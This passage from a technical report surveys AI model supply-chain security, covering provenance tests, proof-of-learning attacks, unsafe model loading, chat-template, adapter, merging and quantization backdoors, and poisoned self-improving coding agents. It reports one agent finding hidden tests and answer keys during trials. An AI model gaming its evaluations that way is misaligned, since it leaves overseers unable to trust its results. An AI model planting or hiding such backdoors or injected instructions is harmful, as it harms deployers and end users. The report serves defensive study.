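A dishonest supplier can defeat the exact version of the test by shuffling the hidden units and adjusting their connections to match. This requires no retraining and leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so any backdoor survives. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test that first realigns the units. It reliably separated related from unrelated pairs of models, even after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch, but it doesn't give exact probabilities. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) studies a similar disguise that also rescales weights and changes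 the outputs by at most 0.0001.

Heavier changes can hide ancestry too. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that lengthy further training and structured pruning, which removes whole parts of a network, can weaken tests based on weights. *AttnDiff* (2026) notes that paraphrasing can disrupt tests based on generated text. Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor the developers of Stemma tested their methods against a supplier deliberately trying to evade them. So although a clear match is good evidence of descent, failing to find one does little to show that a model is original.

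A merged model has several parents, and tests that look for a single best match can miss some of them. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) instead presents a method that selects a set of models from a pool of candidates. The set is designed to include every true ancestor in the pool with at least a chosen probability.

### Rerunning part of the training

An attestation is only as trustworthy as whoever signs it. Several methods try to let an outsider check the training run itself.

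In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that the trainer save checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the order of the training data and the settings. A verifier picks some of the intervals, starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of each, and repeats the training. If W is the saved checkpoint at the end of an interval and W′ is the verifier's result, the interval passes when

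distance(W, W′) ≤ δ,

where δ is a small tolerance. Repeating 1% of the training costs about 1% of the original computation. Storage is a bigger burden. A checkpoint that someone can resume from often needs about 14 bytes per weight, because it includes running averages that the training program keeps. For a model the size of Instella-MoE, with 16 billion weights, that is about 220 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 220 terabytes for 1,000 of them. The original experiments used image classifiers, the largest of which had roughly 25 million weights.

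The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 from left to right gives 1. Adding the last two first gives a total of 0, because the format cannot represent −99,999,999 and rounds it to −100,000,000. Different chips split long sums in different ways, and even the same chip may add the pieces in a different order on a second run. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow.

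An attacker can use the tolerance to get a false record accepted. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) created records that passed verification but took less computation to produce than honest training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023) found attacks that needed even less computation and worked under a wider range of verification settings. They concluded that nobody can make the method provably secure without a better understanding of how training behaves.

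Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the need for a tolerance in some cases. They trained at higher precision than the result required, rounded the intermediate values, and recorded which way to round the borderline ones. A verifier could then reproduce the weights exactly on three types of graphics chip. The largest model they tested was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. The method needs extra computation and storage, and a complete check requires repeating the entire run.

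*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check a trainer's claims about the data used. The trainer commits in advance to a random seed, which makes it harder to choose a convenient data order afterwards. The verifier then checks the model's predictions, because models briefly get better at predicting text they have just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data that the trainer claims to have used, the claim is suspect. Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model for their experiments, and their checks caught all the attacks on proof of learning published by then.

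These checks are better at catching missing data than secret additions, because verifiers can't measure the model's response to documents they have never seen. Repeating part of the training could reveal an addition, but only if the verifier repeats the interval that contains it. The five fully poisoned batches that taught Pythia to switch to German could fit into a single interval. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats ten chosen at random, the chance of including that one is 1%.

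### Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to prove that a model was trained correctly, tested on an image classifier with 10 million weights. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step on 16 examples. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and Instella-MoE is 1,600 times as large as the classifier.

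Adapter training is easier to prove because it changes far fewer weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs of adapter training for Llama models with up to 13 billion weights. Such a proof covers the adapter's training but not the origin of the base weights.

The mathematics behind a proof can also fail. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) got a widely used type of proof system to accept false results. Their attack relied on specially designed programs, so it does not directly break a proof of ordinary training, but it is a reason to be careful about new systems. Privacy creates a different problem. If the proof hides the training data, the builder can't screen it for poison and would need a second proof that the data passed some agreed filter.

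Trusted hardware adds far less computing overhead. The processor runs a program in protected memory, computes a hash of the program, and signs a report with a secret key built into the chip. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical queries to language models with up to 70 billion weights. The slowdown could be larger for training across many chips, because the system has to encrypt more traffic between them.

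The owner of a machine may be able to forge its reports. For *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used less than $1,000 of parts to build a device that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory, and extracted signing keys from current Intel and AMD processors with it. With such a key, an attacker can produce valid reports for work done outside the protected memory, including work on NVIDIA's graphics chips. The attack requires physical access, which a supplier has if it trains on its own computers. A report from a machine run by an independent cloud company would be more convincing, provided the supplier couldn't get to the hardware.

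## Loading model files, adapters and converted copies

Even after a builder gets the right files from the right publisher, harmful code or behaviour can enter at each step of preparing the model for use. A program opens the weights, reads the settings and sometimes runs code from the same repository. The builder may then add an adapter, merge the model with others or round its weights to save memory.

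| Step | What can go wrong | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the weights | The file runs a program | Use a format that holds only data |
| Reading settings and scripts | A library runs code that the repository supplies | Update the library, refuse outside code, and load on an isolated machine |
| Formatting messages | The chat template adds hidden instructions | Compare it with the publisher's own template |
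| Adding an adapter | The adapter carries a backdoor | Scan the adapter and compare outputs |
| Merging models | One model passes its backdoor to the result | Check every model and their shared base |
| Rounding the weights | Harmful behaviour appears only in the rounded copy | Test the rounded copy |

### Files that run code when opened

Opening a model file can run malicious code if the model was saved with pickle, Python's built-in tool for storing objects, which many developers use. The weights are only numbers, but a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out as it opens the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that these instructions can import a function, call it or alter an existing object. Pickle files normally use these abilities to rebuild the model, but an attacker can write one that imports the function for running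 operating-system commands and calls it during loading, before anyone has prompted the model.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The *PickleBall* figure includes older repositories, which probably explains much of the difference, so a builder who uses an older model is more likely to encounter pickle.

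One defence is a restricted loader, which carries out only instructions that use functions on an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has restricted loading by default since version 2.6. But the list omits functions that some legitimate models need. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format and found that 15.4% had at least one file the loader would reject. Some libraries turn the restriction off to keep such models working, and builders who use these libraries may not realise it.

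The other defence is a scanner, which reads the instructions without carrying them out. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 697 harmless files, and Fickling flagged almost all of them. ModelScan raised fewer false alarms, but it could not process about 30% of the files and missed both examples of a new attack. None of the three could process seven files packaged in ways that scanners aren't designed to handle. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identifies 22 routes by which common libraries load pickle data, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely.

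Qin and colleagues' own scanner traces what the instructions in a model file would do and asks a language model whether that is a normal way to rebuild a model. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. This is a large improvement, but an attacker could try to mislead the language model with text placed in the file.

Avoiding pickle is simpler. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a format that Hugging Face designed for this purpose. A safetensors file contains a short header listing the blocks of numbers, then the numbers themselves, and no instructions to carry out. The security company Trail of Bits audited the software in 2023. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the results allowed three organisations to start making safetensors their default format.

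Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) lists a flaw in the tool that converts PyTorch files to safetensors, which could allow arbitrary code to run. Builders should therefore convert untrusted pickle files on an isolated machine. Safetensors also doesn't protect against learned backdoors, which involve no malicious code, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out.

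### Settings and scripts beside the weights

Some models with unusual designs need their own Python code to run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, is supposed to run this code only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option. The code can then do anything the user's account can do, such as reading passwords or sending files elsewhere. A builder who needs the option should read the code first and load only the exact revision they read.

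Leaving the option off has not always stopped untrusted code from running. *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a flaw in Transformers before version 5.3.0. A model's settings file could name an attacker's repository, and the library would download and run code from it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports three flaws in the related Diffusers library, which checked for custom code and loaded it in separate steps. An attacker could exploit any difference between what the library checked and what it loaded.

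A milder flaw affects Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), the library can save a repository's script before asking for permission and keep it even if the user refuses. The script does not run then, but a later load that the user trusts might run the saved copy. No fix was available on 1 September 2026.

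Safetensors doesn't prevent problems of this kind, because they arise in the software around the weights. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple would call almost any function named in a model's metadata. The Salesforce and Apple libraries worked only with safetensors files. All three companies have fixed the flaw, and Unit 42 had found no attacks using it by December 2025.

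*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in loading tools advertised as secure, including the "safe mode" of Keras, another machine-learning library. It concludes that no file format can guarantee safe loading. A builder should therefore open a new model for the first time on a machine with no passwords, no valuable files and no internet connection. This limits the damage whichever part of the software is faulty.

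### The chat template

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single piece of text a language model receives. It joins the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, and marks who wrote each part. It runs before every reply. GGUF, the usual format for running models on personal computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Safetensors models normally keep it in a separate file.

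Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed that changing this program is enough to create a backdoor. Let m be the conversation, C(m) the text that the original template produces, and h a hidden instruction. The altered template produces

C′(m) = h followed by C(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger

C′(m) = C(m), otherwise.

This attack has the same structure as the conditional policy at the start of the report, except that ordinary code, rather than the weights, tests for the trigger. Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as it would from a clean template, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the tampering.

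Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families. When the trigger was present, the template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers, and average accuracy on simple factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In all four triggered trials of another test, a shopping agent reached a payment page, sent the customer's card details to the attacker and then completed the purchase normally. Models that followed instructions more faithfully tended to be more vulnerable, so choosing a more capable model may make this problem worse.

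Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning when the team uploaded an altered model. The scans look for malware and unsafe code, and the model's template contained only ordinary text and permitted commands.

A builder can detect the change by comparing the template line by line with the one in the original publisher's repository. This is much easier than searching billions of weights, because the altered lines are readable text. The comparison needs a trustworthy original, and it also flags every legitimate customisation. That would be a serious nuisance for a hub, but someone deploying a single model may have only a few changed lines to read.

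Hubs could still do more to check templates. In April 2026, Hugging Face's 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 520 hours. Fogel and colleagues suggest scanning automatically for templates that search a user's message for a phrase and insert an instruction if they find it, but note that attackers could disguise this pattern.

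### Scanning every public model

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) documents altered templates in real use. On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers, downloaded 2,428 times in total. The "victims" in the title are downloads, which can include several by the same person and may include some by automated systems.

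One attacker's template inserted a fake system instruction when a user typed a trigger phrase. The instruction told the model to download and run a script, which would work if the model was an agent with access to a command line. The other attacker hid a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer at the end of two model files. The models still worked normally because software that loads GGUF files ignores anything after the last block of weights. On the day of the scan, the attacker changed both templates so that the model would ask users to run a command that started the hidden program. Safetensors would have prevented the attacker from hiding the program this way, since its loader rejects files with extra data at the end. It would not have prevented the changes to the templates.

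This kind of scan can find suspicious templates and data outside the area where the weights belong, without running the model. It cannot find a backdoor in the weights. It also misses private repositories, models removed before the scan, and changes an attacker makes afterward. A scan one day earlier would have found the hidden Windows program but not the template changes that made it dangerous.

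Five malicious repositories out of 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but most repositories contain no GGUF files. Compared with the roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories that Fogel and colleagues counted in April, the rate is about one in 36,000. The scanner could recognise only certain kinds of attack, so neither rate is a good estimate of how often public models are malicious.

### How an adapter changes a model

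Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices of weights. The most common kind of adapter, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), changes one of these matrices, W, to

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The supplier chooses a small rank r and uses α to set the strength of the change.

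Full fine-tuning of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns adjusts 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for the same matrix has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 128 times fewer. Adapters therefore take few resources to train and are quick to download.

A small adapter file can still change all of W, because BA has as many entries as W. The matrix A reduces the input to 16 numbers, and B converts them into a change in the output. In principle, one of the 16 could be large only when a trigger is present, while the other 15 produce the adapter's advertised behavior. Doubling α doubles the whole change, and α is usually stored in a separate settings file, so hashes and signatures should cover that file too.

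### Finding a backdoored adapter

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes adapters for a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model used to recognise malicious instructions in text. A small share of poisoned training examples created a reliable backdoor without lowering accuracy on clean inputs. The trigger in training was a reference to one RFC, a numbered document about internet standards. The adapter then responded to any RFC reference but not to similar references to other bodies' standards, such as ISO's, so a tester who tried only ISO references would have missed the backdoor.

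Attackers can also make adapter backdoors less likely to activate by accident. *Causal Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open Weight LoRA Models* reports false triggering rates 50% to 70% lower than those of earlier attacks, across six models. The method lets an attacker adjust the backdoor's strength without retraining.

BA contains every change the adapter makes, so a scanner doesn't have to search the base weights. In *Token-Level Generalization*, simple measures of the size of BA perfectly separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also reports perfect separation on adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. It doesn't test the detector against attackers who adapt to it, leaving that for future work.

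A third experiment, in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), had a much worse result. A language model read a one-page summary of each adapter's weight changes and flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. These adapters changed only the attention matrices, which move information between tokens, but part of the summary described the MLP, which processes each token separately. When the same language model read a comparison of outputs, it flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one of 48 clean ones. A simple script using the same comparison flagged 25 backdoored adapters and no clean ones.

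The perfect scores and the zero came from scanners that measured different things on different adapters, so they don't really contradict each other, but they do show how much a scanner's success can depend on the test conditions. The size-based detector in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* needs recalibrating for each base model, while the detector that tests behaviour worked on other models without adjustment. It would be reasonable to use both detectors.

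Like the lineage tests described earlier, the output comparison is better suited to checking one model than to searching a hub. If one adapter in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about one in 25 flagged adapters would actually contain one. A builder choosing a single adapter could reject a flagged one and pick another.

Adding a clean adapter on top of a backdoored one does not cancel the backdoor. If the backdoored adapter adds D₁ to a weight matrix W and the clean one adds D₂, the result is W + D₁ + D₂, which still includes all of D₁. The clean adapter might interfere with the backdoor by chance, but there is no reason to expect it.

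Averaging the two changes would halve D₁. If a tool instead averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately, and both adapters use the same scaling, the product is

¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂).

The backdoored part, B₁A₁, falls to a quarter of its strength. However, neither adapter contained the two mixed terms, so testing the adapters separately cannot show how the combination will behave.

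### When merging dilutes a backdoor

Builders also merge whole models, usually ones that different people fine-tuned from the same base. If θ₀ is the base and τᵢ is the change that fine-tuning made in model i, the average of n models is

θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)/n.

*Backdoor Vectors* (2025) applies this arithmetic to attacks. It defines a backdoor vector, b, as the weights of a backdoored fine-tuned model minus those of a clean one. Adding b to a model inserts the backdoor, and subtracting it weakens the backdoor. If n models are averaged and only one is backdoored, the result contains b/n.

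Whether b/n is enough to keep the backdoor working depends on how strong the backdoor was. Suppose the full vector raises the score of the attacker's output by 6 points when the trigger is present, and that output needs a 2-point rise to beat the normal one. If the effect shrinks in proportion, the backdoor still works after merging two models, which leaves 3 points, but fails after merging four, which leaves 1.5. Real networks are less regular, but *Merge Hijacking* (2025) lists merging with clean models among existing defences.

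An attacker who expects a merge can prepare for it. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack in which one malicious model compromises the merged model. The attack worked poorly when the attacker trained only an adapter, so *LoBAM* (2024) developed a version that works with an adapter alone and tested it on image classifiers. *Merge Hijacking* extended the attack to language models. *Backdoor Vectors* found that combining several backdoor vectors into one produced a backdoor that survived merging better. Merging with clean models is therefore most useful against attackers who did not plan for it.

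Dilution also fails when the models share a backdoor. If k of the n models contain the same b, the average contains kb/n. If the backdoor is in the base, it is part of θ₀, and averaging does not reduce it. Since merging normally requires a shared base, a builder can't avoid this risk just by choosing models from different suppliers, even if all of them are honest.

### Backdoors that appear after rounding

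Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small set of allowed values. Four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. In the simplest scheme, with a gap of s between allowed values, a weight w becomes

q(w) = s × round(w/s).

If s is 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Many full-precision models therefore produce the same rounded model, even though they may behave differently from each other.

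*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) was the first study to turn quantization into an attack. The researchers trained a harmful model and calculated how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value. They then trained the harmful behaviour out of the full-precision model while keeping every weight within its range. The published model appeared harmless, but rounding its weights restored the harmful behaviour. They demonstrated the attack with models that wrote insecure code, inserted the attacker's content into their answers or refused reasonable requests.

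Later work extended the attack to more rounding methods. *Mind the Gap* (2025) covers the more complicated ones used for GGUF files, and *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) covers several 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

This attack can get past a careful builder, who may download a correctly signed model, confirm its hash, test it thoroughly at full precision and then activate the harmful behaviour by rounding it. But the rounded model may misbehave without any further trigger. If it writes insecure code or refuses reasonable requests in ordinary use, running ordinary tests on the rounded copy has a good chance of revealing the problem.

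A builder must therefore test the same files that will be deployed. The builder should first add the adapters, do any merging and round the weights, then record hashes of everything that affects the model's behaviour, including the template and settings. The tests should use those files and the same loading software as the finished product, because some programs can replace the supplied template with their own. A builder who offers 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions needs to test each one.

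Many builders download a copy that somebody else has rounded. If the conversion tool and its settings are public, the builder can round the original weights and check that the result matches the download. A match is good evidence that whoever converted the model didn't tamper with it, but the builder still has to test the rounded copy, because the original publisher could have designed the weights to become harmful after rounding.

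## Securing the code and AI tools that build the model

A builder who checks a download by comparing it with their own rounded copy of the original weights relies on the program that does the rounding and on the compiler that produced that program. A compiler turns readable source code into machine instructions that hardly anyone reads. Models now write and check much of the software used in training, so a builder has to treat them as part of the toolchain too.

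### How a compiler can reinsert a flaw into clean code

Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) showed that a compiler can contain a flaw that appears nowhere in its source code. Attackers can hide such a flaw because programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles and use each version to compile the next.

Thompson's harmless example is the symbol \v, which stands for a vertical tab in the C language. To add it, a programmer first writes the tab's character number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new compiler translates \v into 11, so the programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with \v. Every later version of the compiler still translates \v into 11, even though the number no longer appears in the source.

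An attacker can make a flaw persist in the same way:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the computer's login program. Whenever the compiler processes that program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
2. The attacker adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the compiled result.
3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
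4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source.

Anyone who then compiles the clean compiler source gets a compromised compiler, which adds the secret password when it compiles a clean login program. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

### Checking one compiler with another

In 2009, David A. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, presented a way to detect this attack using a second compiler. Let A be the compiler under test and s its published source. In the simplest case, the supplier says that A came from compiling s with a compiler built from the same source. The tester chooses an unrelated compiler, T, and takes three steps:

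1. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B.
2. Compile s with B to get another compiler, C.
3. Compare C with A, byte by byte.

B and A are different files, because T translates code in its own way. But B does what s specifies, and so does A if it has not been compromised. Given the same input, they should produce the same output, so C should be identical to A. The table illustrates this with invented file sizes.

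| File | If A is honest | If A is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| A, the compiler under test | 1,000,000 bytes | 1,004,000 bytes |
| B, made by compiling s with T | 1,300,000 bytes | 1,300,000 bytes |
| C, made by compiling s with B | 1,000,000 bytes | 1,000,000 bytes |
| Comparison of A and C | Identical | Different |

The test needs the second compiler because, if the tester used only A to recompile A's source, a compromised A could reproduce itself exactly and pass.

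The test assumes that T can compile s and has no hidden flaw that affects that compilation, though T can be slow or even malicious in other ways. It also assumes that the compiler that s describes is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input, and that the tester's machine and comparison program are trustworthy. A match shows only that A corresponds to s, so somebody still has to read s for flaws in the source code itself.

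An attacker can defeat the test by compromising both compilers, but the tester can choose the second compiler, T, after the attack or write a new one. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted one. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler for building an operating system from source, later got identical results on three operating systems with three major versions of GCC. Wheeler considers this only limited reassurance, because the three checks relied on closely related software.

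### When models help to build models

A model can affect its successor by writing training examples, writing the training code, filtering the data or grading answers. Roesner and Kohno (2026) note in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes much of the code for its own later versions, although people review that code.

A compromised coding model could add a subtle mistake to the program that loads the data. A compromised filter could let certain documents through, and a compromised grader could give slightly higher scores to answers with some hidden feature. For the compromise to persist as the compiler flaw does, the model would also have to make its successor do the same to the next model.

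Unlike the compiler attack, all of this leaves records that a builder can keep, such as code changes, filtering decisions and scores. But there may be far too many records to read, and each score may look normal on its own.

An uncompromised AI tool can also introduce poison if it reads malicious content. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) studies a teacher agent that generates training examples by browsing websites, some of which an attacker has compromised. Of about 54,000 examples, 1,242 (2.3%) were poisoned.

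### Why training has no exact equivalent of double-compiling

Two training runs on the same data normally produce different weights, even without tampering, because of the rounding differences described earlier. Even if a builder could remove those differences, nothing determines the exact scores a grader should give, whereas source code fully determines what a deterministic compiler should output. If a builder replaces the grader with another company's model, the two graders will score some answers differently even if neither has been tampered with. The finished weights will then differ too, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

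The builder could accept weights that match only approximately, but an attacker could then hide changes within the tolerance, as happened with proof of learning. Even an exact match would show only that the weights came from the stated code and data, and the data, unlike a compiler's source code, is too large to read.

A looser comparison can still be useful. For example, a builder could run filters from two developers and examine the documents on which they disagree. If the filters agreed on 99% of 155 million documents, the builder would have 1.55 million left to examine. Even if 250 poisoned documents were all in that group, they would make up only one in 6,200. This narrows the search considerably, but the documents on which the filters agree could still include poisoned ones.

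### A coding agent that rewrites itself

Roesner and Kohno tested a version of the compiler attack on three coding agents that improve themselves: the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. Each agent attempts a set of programming tasks, studies its results, and then changes its own instructions or code, but not the underlying model. The attacker controls only the tasks and their tests.

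The main experiment tested whether the agents would learn to turn off certificate checks. These checks confirm that a program has reached the right website. Without them, an attacker who intercepts the connection can impersonate the site. In the five poisoned tasks, every test server had a certificate that a normal check would reject, so an agent could pass only by turning the check off. The clean tasks were identical except that their certificates were valid.

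After the agents had gone through several rounds of self-improvement, the researchers tested each one three times on each of ten ordinary tasks. None of these tasks required turning off the check.

| Agent | Model | Solutions with the flaw, in each poisoned run |
|---|---|---|
| DGM, modified | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 |
| DGM, modified | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 |
| DGM, modified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 |
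| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 |

Agents that improved themselves on the clean tasks never produced the flaw. DGM's original instructions told it to make general improvements, and in early trials it never created a tool that wrote insecure code. The researchers had to change those instructions, which a real attacker in their scenario could not do. SICA and Hyperagents did not need this change.

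The same model could act safely in one agent but not in another. In DGM, Sonnet 4.5 wrote tools that looked for a valid certificate or turned off the certificate check only on request. In SICA, it wrote an instruction to turn off the check "when needed" and then followed that instruction on every ordinary task. With gpt-oss-120b, DGM created an unsafe tool in one run but never used it.

The type of flaw also mattered. The researchers began with five and dropped three after early trials: a missing access check, unsafe execution of text as code, and a failure to check where web links redirect. The fourth, a backdoor that returned private data in response to a keyword, mostly failed, apparently because the agents treated it as specific to one data source. The fifth, turning off certificate checks, is a common shortcut that models can already write.

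Using what they had learned, Roesner and Kohno found two more flaws that all three agents adopted at least partly: loading settings files unsafely and failing to verify the signatures on login tokens and similar data. The second flaw appeared in 43 of 48 ordinary solutions from DGM, 15 from SICA and 35 from Hyperagents.

One contaminated agent of each kind then continued improving itself on different tasks. The table shows how many of 30 ordinary solutions still turned off the certificate check.

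| Tasks used for further improvement | DGM | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean versions of those tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tests, plus one on certificates | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Clean tasks did not help because code without the check still works on an honest website, so the agent lost no points for leaving the check out. Only tests designed by someone who knew about the flaw made much difference. Even then, only Hyperagents removed the flaw completely. DGM kept its unsafe tool, and SICA kept a weaker version of the instruction.

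These results come from a small number of runs in which every task was poisoned. Nobody knows whether a few poisoned tasks in a large benchmark would be enough. Since the weights never changed, the experiment also doesn't show that a compromised model can corrupt its successor's weights.

### Compromised software packages

Ordinary software is a more immediate risk. LiteLLM is a library that lets programs use many companies' models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. These versions searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attacker. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, and that the attack probably began with Trivy, a security scanner the project used to check its own code.

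The project then introduced a new release system with isolated environments and stricter checks. According to GCVE's vulnerability record *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026), another malicious version appeared on 21 October. It contained a program for stealing credentials and a backdoor for running commands, and it ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program never used LiteLLM. As with the compromised compiler, reading the public source would not have revealed the malicious code, because it wasn't there. Somebody must have added it while building or uploading the package.

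Training libraries are also vulnerable to attack. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) describes an April attack on a popular one, in which malicious versions collected developers' credentials and published infected package versions. None of these attacks is known to have altered a model, but an attacker could use credentials stolen from a training machine to replace its data or weights.

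### Tool descriptions and agent skills

An AI agent reads a short description of each tool to decide when and how to use it, so a false description can change what the agent does even if the tool's code is sound. Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed 284 distinct attacks, and the largest share targeted tools or the way agents call them.

An agent skill is a folder containing a description, longer instructions and often scripts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the threats into seven categories covering 19 scenarios.

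| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | An attacker imitates the name of a popular skill |
| Consent abuse | The author changes a skill after the user approves it, and the approval still applies |
| Prompt injection | The instructions include an action that the description doesn't mention |
| Code execution | A script installs malware and returns a normal-looking result |
| Data theft | A skill copies passwords or a whole code project |
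| Persistence | A skill changes files that the agent reads in later sessions |
| Spread between agents | A compromised agent passes malicious instructions to others |

The first six have occurred in documented attacks or demonstrations involving skills, while the seventh has not. An agent normally loads every installed skill's description when it starts, so a malicious description can take effect even if the agent never uses the skill.

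Scanning the folder has limits, because a skill can tell the agent to read instructions from a website. In June 2026, the company Air Security demonstrated this with a skill that passed every scanner it was tested on. The researchers put the malicious instructions on the website after people had installed the skill, and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. In the company's survey of 142,836 published skills, 17,822 (12.5%) relied on untrusted outside instructions.

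### Why deleting a bad skill may not be enough

Many agents read standing instructions from files such as AGENTS.md at the start of every session. A malicious skill can add a line to one of these files, and the agent can't tell it from one the user wrote. The line remains after the user deletes the skill. A skill can also change the agent's settings so that dangerous actions no longer need approval.

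Copies of a malicious skill may also survive after platforms remove it. Li and colleagues describe a July 2026 campaign whose malicious skill was installed more than 1.7 million times. The hosting platforms removed it within 12 hours of being notified, but copies remained on other sites and on users' machines because the skills system has no way to recall them.

The skill may have affected code, filtered data and weights that the agent helped the builder produce. Deleting the skill does not change them, just as deleting Thompson's additions from the source did not clean the compiler. It is safer to restore the agent's files from a copy made before the skill was installed, replace any credentials the agent could read, and redo the work it did after the installation. This is practical only if the builder has recorded which agent produced what.

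### Controls for the toolchain

**Pinned dependencies.** The builder should pin every package to an exact version and hash, including packages that other packages bring in. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the software, escaped the March attack because it used pinned versions. Waiting a few days before accepting a new release would also have avoided that attack, though urgent security fixes may need exceptions. The builder should treat skills, and any web pages they rely on, the same way.

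**Isolated builds.** The builder can download approved packages first, then build the software on an isolated machine like the one recommended earlier for opening new models. This limits what malicious code can steal, but the code could still alter the software being built. Where possible, the builder should build each package from its source on two separate machines and compare the files. This could have exposed the October version of LiteLLM, whose extra code was not in the source.

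Tests should also be isolated, with the grader's files kept on a system that the model under test can't reach. In early trials of Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 found the hidden tests and reference answers in the history of the task files.

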